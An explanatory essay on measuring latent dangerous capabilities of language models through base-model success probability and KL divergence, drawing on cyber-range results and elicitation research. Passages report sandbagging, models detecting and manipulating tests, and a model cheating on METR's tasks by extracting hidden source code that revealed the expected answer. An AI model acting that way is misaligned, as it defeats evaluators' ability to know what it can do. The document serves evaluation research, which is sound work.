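# The probability a pretrained model gives a dangerous behaviour as a measure of latent capability

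## Latent capabilities and how evaluators look for them

A latent capability is something a language model does not do by default but can be brought to do with little added information. Laboratories and governments worry about latent capabilities when the behaviour is dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. If a test misses such a capability, a company may release the model with too little protection. One proposed measure of how deeply a capability is hidden is the probability that the model gave the dangerous behaviour before its makers trained it to be an assistant.

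### From text prediction to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer continuation follows by multiplication. For a prompt x and a continuation made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

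In the standard design, none of these factors is exactly zero, so the model gives some probability, however small, to every possible text, including working attack code. In this sense, whether a model "can" write such code is a question of degree.

To sample text from a model, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the model gives one token a probability of 90 per cent and the only alternative 10 per cent, a temperature of 1 leaves those figures unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the less likely token to about 1 per cent, and a temperature of 2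 raises it to 25 per cent. How often a model shows a rare behaviour therefore depends partly on the temperature the tester picks. Some sampling rules drop unlikely tokens altogether, so a behaviour that needs one of those tokens will never appear, however many samples the tester draws.

Developers build the model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, refuse requests or earn reward by reasoning. A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or list similar questions, since web pages contain both.

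Everything after pretraining is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers so that it learns to write like a helpful respondent. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. Developers use both methods to teach refusal as well as skill. Both methods change how likely the same model is to produce different outputs. A behaviour that the base model showed once in a thousand samples may become routine. Post-training may also nearly remove a behaviour the base model showed readily from the assistant's answers, while leaving much of what produced it in the parameters.

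### What depends on the result

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would make severe harm easier to cause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on such risks, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and must have safeguards. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm.

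OpenAI defines two ways for a model to reach Critical in hacking. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened real systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, and it announced before the release of Sol's successor, Astra, that it could not rule out Critical for that model.

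Such ratings affect who can use which version of a model. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical and launched it with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security work, keeping a more permissive version for a smaller group of approved users. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also ran an alignment evaluation that could have blocked internal use.

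Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, also pairs capability thresholds with protections. A model reaches one threshold if it gives significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It reaches another if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer use it to decide whether development and deployment may go ahead.

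In the policy, Anthropic also expects that the first safety arguments about the risk of a misaligned system sabotaging its developer's work may be simple and rely heavily on capability limitations. Such an argument holds only if a model that scores badly on a test of a capability really lacks that capability. Company frameworks like this one also matter outside the companies that write them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to such frameworks, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a further document to align its own practices with the Californian and European rules.

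### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, examines frontier models before and after release. For example, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results for three OpenAI models on its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into on its own.

AISI had left a weak route into its earlier ranges for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. It wanted to learn whether models could discover and exploit an attack path in a network whose design had already been through a security review, according to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra got in on all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026)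 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The models ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the results show what the models can do, not what a customer can get from them. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, and no security team was watching the network, which makes their successes somewhat less impressive. AISI nonetheless described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". According to Thesis9, it also said that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

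The Astra models in this test ran without safeguards, but they were not base models. OpenAI had already post-trained them to act as agents, including whatever training taught them to use tools and keep working on a problem for many hours. AISI removed an obstacle to the behaviour but left the effects of that training in place.

### Three readings of a low score

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could mean that it lacks the capability, in which case no prompt, tool or modest amount of training would have got the model into the network. The capability may instead be present but not elicited, because something in the set-up kept it from showing. Or the model may have withheld it, either by openly refusing or by sandbagging, which is strategic underperformance on an evaluation.

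Chance makes these harder to tell apart. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five will still fail twelve times in a row about 7 per cent of the time, and a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will do so about 99 per cent of the time.

One test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to elicit a capability the model already had. The model did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. This puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the harness, the software that feeds the game to the model and passes its moves back. According to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after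 every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the old messages instead of deleting them. Without retraining, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

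Something similar happened when the consulting firm Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that runs a model, then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. Much of the difference in the original ranking therefore depended on the software running the models.

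Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside evaluation, found that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI then found that the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. The two findings need not conflict, because the targets differed and AISI's setup error gave the model a head start. But anyone who had taken Irregular's finding as a general limit on the model, rather than a result on those targets, would have had to revise that conclusion.

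Withholding is a different problem, because better software does not fix it. Switching off safeguards deals with open refusals, but not with a model that recognises a test and does badly on purpose, a possibility that OpenAI lists among its research areas. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. A model can also raise its score by cheating. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a software task AI systems can complete, detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR concluded that its measurement depended heavily on how it treated such attempts.

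### How evaluators try to bring capabilities out

Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model show what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the usual techniques. Testers prompt the model to plan or to split a task into parts. They give it tools, such as a command line or internet access. They place it in a scaffold, a program that runs it through rounds of work and revision, or have several copies criticise each other. They also generate many answers and keep the best.

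AISI cites research in which the gains from such methods were equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The institute also calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and finds that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Its protocol therefore calls for pilot studies, a proper baseline and reports of negative as well as positive results. AISI also uses elicitation to model attackers, who differ in their skill with prompts, knowledge of the field and computing budget.

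Generating many answers is the method closest to using probability directly. If a model succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts, 100 independent attempts will include at least one success about 63 per cent of the time. Someone who can recognise a success, for instance by testing whether an exploit works, can therefore obtain a rare behaviour fairly dependably without changing the model.

None of these techniques gives evaluators a point at which to stop. A success proves that the model has the capability, but after a failure evaluators can't know whether another week of work on the prompts would have succeeded. Two teams with different skills may also reach different conclusions about the same model.

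### A scale of depth

One proposal is to measure a latent capability by how likely the base model is to produce the behaviour. An evaluator fixes a prompt, a sampling rule and a judge (the rule, program or model that decides whether an output counts as the behaviour), then estimates the success probability, which is the chance that one sampled output passes. A behaviour that appears once in a hundred samples is much closer to the surface than one that appears once in a trillion. A related measure, the KL cost, is the smallest change to the model's distribution that would make it show the behaviour at a stated rate, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

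Testing the base model is useful because it has not yet been trained to refuse, or been through the reward-driven training that might lead it to hide what it can do. Measuring probabilities can also distinguish between models that score zero on an ordinary test, since two models that fail every run may differ a millionfold in how likely they were to succeed.

An alternative heuristic is the effort needed to elicit the behaviour, measured by how little fine-tuning brings it out or how many hours of work on prompts it takes to raise performance noticeably. If only a huge, carefully curated prompt or a complicated training set-up works, the capability is deep, meaning that someone would have to seek it deliberately or it would surface by itself perhaps two or three models later. Effort is a vaguer measure than probability, and different ways of counting it may disagree. Its advantage is that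 it reflects the work an attacker has to do. The effort required also depends on who is doing the work. In the ARC-AGI-3 episode, it took only two settings, but someone had to think of them.

The base-model scale depends less on that skill, but somebody still has to choose the prompt. It also works poorly for tasks like Zero Energy. A 15-hour break-in requires a very long chain of tokens, and a base model with no training as an agent may go off task early in nearly every sample. Its success probability could be too small to measure even where ordinary post-training would soon make the behaviour common. A low value might then reflect unfamiliarity with the format more than a lack of hacking knowledge.

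As of December 2026, no laboratory or institute appears to report base-model probabilities of dangerous behaviours in its evaluations. AISI's protocol does not include the measure, and the three models in the Zero Energy test had all been post-trained, although AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a version it calls "railfree", access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's list of materials included no base model. Anthropic commits to capability evaluations but not to particular methods, and its Risk Reports cover models it has deployed publicly or internally. A base model used only for further training would not obviously count as deployed, and people still disagree about whether evaluators should test base models at all.

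## What "the probability of a behaviour" means

The claim that a base model has a one in a million chance of writing a working exploit is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt (or distribution of prompts), the sampling rule, the set of outputs that count as the behaviour, and the judge. Changing any of these can change the probability by orders of magnitude, even if the model's parameters stay the same.

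For a prompt x, let q(y | x) be the probability that the model produces the output y under the chosen sampling rule. Let J(x, y) be 1 if the judge accepts that output and 0 if it doesn't. The success probability is then

p(x) = Σ q(y | x) × J(x, y),

where the sum runs over every possible output y. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the same quantity under the name "elicitation probability". They applied it to questions designed to draw instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances out of Anthropic's Claude models, including two base models.

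p(x) is the total probability of the outputs that the judge accepts. With a perfect judge, these would be exactly the outputs that show the behaviour, but real judges accept some that do not and reject some that do.

### The sampling rule

Besides setting the temperature, testers often restrict which tokens can be drawn. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 90 per cent. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

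Sampling settings can have a large effect on a base model's success rate. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) tested several models on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The base model Llama-3.1-8B got 54 per cent right at a temperature of 0.6 with a 90 per cent nucleus, and 37 per cent at a temperature of 1 with the full vocabulary. The larger Llama-3-70B fell from 78 to 63.5 per cent, while its instruction-trained version lost less than three points. The full-vocabulary figure describes the distribution that pretraining produced, and the higher figure is closer to what a sensible user would get, but neither is the "true" success probability.

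Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it gives one output per prompt and p(x) can only be 0 or 1. In a study of memorised text, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted LLaMA 1 13B, a base model, with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding did not reproduce the next lines exactly, but top-k sampling with k = 40 does so with probability 0.143, about one time in seven.

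### One string, or any output with the same meaning

Suppose a model writes a 200-token answer, choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Any particular answer then has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. But there are 2²⁰⁰ such answers, and if half of them are correct, the model answers correctly half the time.

Real base models are more predictable than that on exam questions, but the gap remains enormous. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, the effective number of choices a model has at each token. For Llama-3-70B on the MMLU questions it was 1.31, or about 0.39 bits per token. At that rate a typical 200-token answer has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴, although the same model, under the same sampling rule, got 78 per cent of the questions right. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that a sequence with probability 10⁻²¹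 needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear at least once with 95 per cent probability. An evaluator who computed the probability of one example answer and treated it as the probability of the behaviour could dismiss a behaviour that most samples would show.

The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that share a meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) writes the probability of a meaning c as

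p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every string s that expresses c.

Nobody can list all those strings, so the method samples answers from the model, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and adds up the likelihoods within each group.

Cooper and colleagues show that the list grows quickly even if it includes only near-copies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two token positions. Most have almost no probability, but a few add substantially to the total. For the *Gatsby* passage, counting two near-copies alongside the exact text raises the total from 0.143 to 0.358. In some other cases, the exact text had a probability of zero, while its near-copies together had more than 0.85. The number of changed tokens is only a rough measure of how much the meaning changes. One changed token can reverse an instruction,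 and a good paraphrase may share few tokens with the original.

Jones and colleagues ran into the same problem with dangerous instructions. The measure that took the least compute was the probability of one fixed sentence explaining how to make a toxic gas. It doesn't count an equally correct sentence that names the ingredients in the opposite order. The measure is still useful because a single pass through the model gives the sentence's exact probability, which is a lower bound on the probability that the model gives an answer accepted by any judge that would accept that sentence. However, the bound may be too low to be informative.

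### Surface form competition

The split of probability between different wordings first attracted attention as a problem with multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A language model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options. That leaves little for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath", so the model may rank "puddle" higher. Similarly, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but picks "Canada" if the correct option reads "U.S. of A."

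Holtzman and colleagues proposed to divide out how common each phrase is in general:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:").

A rare phrase then scores well if the question makes it much more likely than usual. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, this scoring method raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33 to 58 per cent. But on the easier part of ARC, another set of school science questions, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent.

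In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out when competition between wordings could change which option a model ranks highest. Synonyms can take at most the probability that falls outside the listed options. If a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still rank first.

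Newer models still have this problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on English text with one trained on a Spanish translation of the same text, so both were trained on the same facts. With a billion parameters each, the English model scored 71.6 per cent on the easier ARC questions and the Spanish one 66.3 per cent. Dividing out the frequency of each phrase still left a gap of more than four points. When the models wrote out their answers instead, the scores were 33.1 and 33.2 per cent.

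Rewording only the correct option, and keeping whichever wording the model gave the highest probability, raised accuracy on ARC by about 8 points for the smallest models and 14 for the larger ones. Some of that gain is automatic, because the correct option was scored on several wordings and the others on only one. Janeiro and colleagues therefore recommend rewording every option and comparing the most probable wording of each. Doing so shrank the gaps between their matched models. They found similar sensitivity to wording in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

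Taking the best wording tests whether a model has a piece of knowledge in any form. The success probability is instead the sum over all wordings, because a user who samples from the model may receive any of them.

A model can also score well on a multiple-choice question when it would rarely give the correct answer unprompted. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish the probability of the correct answer itself from its share of the probability among the listed options. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 per cent and three wrong answers a combined 2 per cent, the correct answer's share is 50 per cent. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian base models under two reasonable set-ups, which differed in this and several other respects, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other.

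### One prompt, or a distribution of prompts

Chance can enter through the output, the prompt or both. At a fixed prompt, p(x) describes what happens when somebody samples again and again. Over a distribution of prompts D, the average success probability is

p(D) = the mean of p(x) when x is drawn from D.

The same average can describe very different models. Suppose one model succeeds once in a thousand samples on every prompt, while another always succeeds on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. Both have an average of 0.001. The first model will eventually succeed on any prompt if somebody keeps sampling. With the second, resampling a prompt that has failed won't help, but anyone who finds a prompt that works can repeat the behaviour every time and share the prompt.

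Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the case where all the randomness comes from the prompts. They run small models at temperature 0, so each input has a fixed output, and ask how often a randomly drawn input makes a chosen token the most likely one. In their tests, the rate ranged from one in 100,000 inputs to one in a billion.

Jones and colleagues keep the two kinds of chance apart. They calculate p(x) for each query and then look at how the values are spread, paying most attention to the highest. If users send n queries and take one output from each, the chance of at least one success is

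1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

This can be close to one even when every p(x) is small. A developer worried about a billion ordinary conversations needs that figure, but one worried about a determined attacker needs the largest p(x) the attacker could find. For a latent capability, the largest value is usually the relevant one, because an average over ordinary prompts mostly reflects how rarely the subject comes up.

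### How the prompt changes the answer

A base model learned to continue documents written by people of very different ability. Holtzman and colleagues write that language models "only model what people are likely to write". If a prompt looks like a question on a beginners' forum, a faithful continuation will often be wrong, even when the model could continue a specialist's report correctly.

For example, suppose that a model continues a prompt correctly in half of the samples where it writes as an expert would, and in none of the others. If the prompt produces expert text in one sample in 10,000, the probability p of a correct continuation is 0.00005. If adding a heading that names a technical journal raises the chance of expert text to one half, p becomes 0.25. The heading makes p 5,000 times higher without giving any information about the problem.

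Worked examples in the prompt can do the same, since they show the task and the standard of the answers. Qian and colleagues found that five examples and several alternative prompts gave consistently useful results for base models, which often cannot infer the task from a short prompt. Janeiro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which superficial formatting choices changed scores by up to 76 points.

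A prompt can make a model much more likely to give the right kind of output without making that output more likely to be correct. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much probability models put on the listed answers to MMLU questions. With neither the question nor the options in the prompt, the share was about zero. Listing the options without the question raised it to 67 per cent on average, but accuracy stayed between 24 and 30 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Adding the question then raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and the share by only 3. Two of the base models they tested, OPT 30B and GPT-3's curie, were most accurate with the plain question, the format in which they put the least probability on the options.

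A tester can also inflate p by putting too much help in the prompt. If the prompt contains most of a working exploit, p may be close to one for any model that can copy text. It then measures the prompt writer's knowledge as much as the model's, so a reported p means little without the prompt.

### "Cannot" and "would rarely write this here"

A low p may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but rarely writes that kind of text after that kind of prompt. Evaluators call the skill a capability and the tendency to use it a propensity.

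Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. In the standard model of a capability, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with the model's ability θ:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply success depends on ability. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, success requires θ to lie within an "ideal band" between a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

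P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

where A is a scaling factor that brings the peak up to one. One of their examples is a system with a taste for red objects that has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, it can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. In neither case does failure mean that it can't compare two numbers.

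Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that existing tests often mix up capability and propensity when their questions vary in difficulty. To measure tendencies such as risk aversion, they wrote questions easy enough that ability should not decide the outcome. They then instructed models to lean one way or the other, in seven steps, and in most cases the measured tendency followed the instructions closely. They also tried to predict which questions a model would get right. On benchmarks the predictor had not seen, using propensities as well as capabilities raised its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, by 0.019. On benchmarks it had seen, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. These results support treating propensity as a separate quantity, but the improvement is modest and the experiments did not concern dangerous behaviours in base models.

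For a base model, one can split the success probability in two:

p = (chance that the output is a real attempt) × (chance that an attempt succeeds).

A model that attempts the task in 0.2 per cent of samples and succeeds in half of those attempts has a p of 0.001. So does a model that always attempts the task and succeeds once in a thousand tries. The first model has considerable skill that it seldom uses, and a better prompt might bring it out immediately. The second may need training or many samples to succeed. The two models cannot be distinguished by p alone, but reading their failed outputs will often distinguish them, since in most of its failures the first model will not have attempted the task.

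Even this split depends on the prompt. A prompt that elicits more attempts may lead the model to imitate less skilled authors, which lowers the success rate per attempt. Rare, unprompted attempts may occur disproportionately in text that resembles expert work.

### Guesses, long tasks and lenient judges

A model that knows nothing about a four-option question will still answer it correctly 25 per cent of the time. By the definition above, p is 0.25, which would suggest a capability very near the surface. The usual correction, which Qian and colleagues include among their options, rescales a score y against the score b that guessing would give:

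corrected score = (y − b) / (1 − b), or zero if that is negative.

A model that knows the answers to a quarter of a set of four-option questions and guesses at the rest will score 43.75 per cent on average, which the correction for guessing reduces to 25. The correction works on average over many questions, but it can't be used to tell whether a particular success was luck. Requiring ten correct answers in a row cuts the chance of success by guessing to about one in a million. Chance also matters when interpreting very small probabilities. A success rate of one in a million would be remarkable for writing a working exploit, but random digits would match a six-digit passcode just as often. A value of p is evidence of capability only to the extent that it exceeds what a model without the capability would achieve.

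Long tasks create the opposite problem. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, all of which must go right. If the model succeeds at each step with probability 0.5, p is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. At 0.9 per step, p is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Less than doubling the success rate on each step makes the model over 100,000 times more likely to complete the whole task. A model with a tiny p for a long task may therefore be fairly good at every part of it, and a modest improvement on each part could be enough for it to sometimes complete the task.

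The result also depends on whether the model can recover from mistakes. If it notices a failed step and can try it up to three times, a success rate of 0.5 per attempt becomes 0.875 per step, and p rises from one in a million to about 7 per cent. A person who can check each step can resample it until it works, which takes about 40 step-attempts on average for the whole task, rather than about a million full runs. Independence between steps is also a strong assumption. If a model works competently throughout nine runs out of ten and fails throughout the tenth, its success rate is 0.9 both on each step and on the whole task.

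The judge causes a different kind of error. In part of their work, Jones and colleagues counted an output as useful instructions if it contained a keyword specific to the substance, an approximation that let them score a great many outputs. But a fluent protocol that names the right ingredient and gets the procedure wrong would pass this check, as would a safety notice warning people never to use that ingredient. Correct instructions that call the ingredient by another name would fail. If 2 per cent of outputs contain the keyword and 1 per cent of those would work, the keyword check gives a p of 0.02, but the probability of correct instructions is 0.0002.

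Researchers can check whether an exploit works by running it against a test machine. Nobody can safely test a protocol for making a pathogen, so a judge for that behaviour has to rely on expert opinion, a written checklist or another model. Base models are harder to judge because they are trained to produce text that resembles the text around it, and a wrong protocol can look very much like a right one.

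## KL divergence as the cost of making a behaviour reliable

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a fixed prompt, let q(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an output y, and let π(y) be the probability of the same output under an altered version of the model, for example after fine-tuning. The divergence of π from q is

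KL(π ‖ q) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / q(y)),

where the sum runs over every possible output. In other words, one draws outputs from the altered model, works out how many times more likely the alteration made each of them, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If the alteration doubles the probability of every output that the altered model can produce, the divergence is one bit, or 0.69 nats.

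The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. If an altered model π never fails and the base model q often does, KL(π ‖ q) can be finite, but KL(q ‖ π) is infinite because q gives some probability to outputs that π never produces. The KL cost of a behaviour uses KL(π ‖ q), which averages over the altered model's outputs.

### The nearest model that always succeeds

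Many different distributions always show a given behaviour A. One might repeat a single successful answer, while another spreads its probability over thousands of them. To find the one nearest the base model, let p be the base model's success probability at this prompt, and let q_A be the base model conditioned on A. Conditioning means discarding every output that the judge rejects and dividing the probabilities of the rest by p, so that they add up to one again. For every accepted output, q(y) = p × q_A(y). Substituting this into the definition gives, for any π that always shows A,

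KL(π ‖ q) = log(1/p) + KL(π ‖ q_A).

The first term is the same for every such π. The second is never negative and is zero only when π is q_A. The nearest distribution that always shows the behaviour is therefore q_A, the base model conditioned on the behaviour, and its KL divergence from the base model is −log p. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, state the same result in terms of rejection sampling, which draws outputs from a model and keeps only those that meet a criterion.

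*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses a toy model with five possible outputs, whose probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three pass, so the probability of passing, p, is 0.5. Conditioning on passing changes their probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which gives a KL divergence from the original model of 0.69 nats. A model that always writes the first output also passes every time, but its KL divergence is log(1/0.10), or 2.30 nats. The extra 1.61 nats come from dropping the other two passing outputs, which is not needed to make the model pass every time.

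### Partial reliability

A similar argument covers a target rate r below 100 per cent. The cheapest way to reach it is to multiply the probability of every successful output by r/p and that of every failure by (1 − r)/(1 − p), leaving the proportions within each group alone. The cost is

r × log(r/p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

If p is 10⁻⁴, making the behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of 9.21 nats (13.3 bits), and raising its rate to 50 per cent requires 3.91 nats (5.6 bits). The table gives the values for other starting probabilities.

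| Base success probability | Cost of a 1% rate (nats) | Cost of a 50% rate (nats) | Cost of certainty (nats) | Cost of certainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0 | 1.61 | 4.61 | 6.6 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.04 | 3.91 | 9.21 | 13.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.08 | 6.21 | 13.8 | 19.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.22 | 13.1 | 27.6 | 39.9 |

At a single prompt, the KL divergence needed to make a behaviour reliable is the negative logarithm of its success probability, so both measures rank behaviours by depth in the same order. The logarithm is convenient for long tasks because it turns products into sums. In the earlier example of 20 independent steps, each with a success probability of 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats per step and 13.9 nats in total.

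The first column of divergences shows that a small divergence can make a rare behaviour much more common. A behaviour that the base model shows once in a trillion samples can become a one-in-a-hundred behaviour with a KL divergence of less than a quarter of a nat. KL is an average over outputs, so a large change to 1 per cent of them adds little to it. A measured divergence of 0.3 nats between a base model and its fine-tuned version therefore does not show that fine-tuning left rare behaviours roughly as rare as before.

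### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling means drawing N outputs and keeping the one that scores best. This amounts to sampling once from a new distribution with its own KL divergence from the base model.

With p = 10⁻⁴ and N = 10,000, at least one output passes 63 per cent of the time. Many papers calculate the divergence of best-of-N sampling as

log N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives 8.21 nats here. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another route.

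For a pass/fail judge, the true divergence is lower. The procedure returns a typical success if any of the N outputs passes, and a typical failure otherwise. It therefore changes only the proportion of successes, which is the way to change the success rate with the least divergence. Its divergence is the value given above for r = 0.63, or 5.16 nats.

The formula overestimates the divergence because it assumes a score that ranks every output above or below every other. With such a score, drawing more samples keeps pushing the result further up the ranking. With a pass/fail judge, samples drawn after the first success can't improve the result. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn, while the formula's value grows without limit. In the example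 with p = 10⁻⁴, the formula's value passes 9.21 nats, the divergence needed to make the behaviour certain, at about 27,000 samples. The formula is close to the true divergence only when N is small enough that the same output is almost never drawn twice and the score ranks all the outputs without ties.

A behaviour k nats deep has probability e⁻ᵏ, so one needs about eᵏ samples to have a good chance of seeing it. That is about 10,000 samples at 9.21 nats and nearly 500 million at 20 nats.

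### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, developers often reward good outputs while penalising distance from the model they started with. The training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ q),

where β is the price of each nat. If training could reach any distribution at all, the best one would be

π(y) = q(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where R(y) is the reward and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The optimum is the base model with its outputs reweighted. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

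With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, every successful output gets the same factor, e^(1/β). The odds of success rise by that factor:

r/(1 − r) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

Since the proportions within each group stay the same, this optimum also has the lowest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution with the same success rate. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on success.

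With p = 10⁻⁴, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the optimal success rate from about 1.5 per cent to 69 per cent. Li and Liu (2026) explain such jumps in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. A rare output becomes more likely than a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the difference between their base log-probabilities. A behaviour that seems to appear suddenly during training may therefore only have passed this threshold.

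The same β also gives different success rates for different models. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90 per cent success rate takes a β of about 0.23 if the base model's success rate, p, is 10 per cent, and about 0.45 if p is 50 per cent. He therefore recommends that developers choose a target rate and calculate β from it, although they need an estimate of p to do so.

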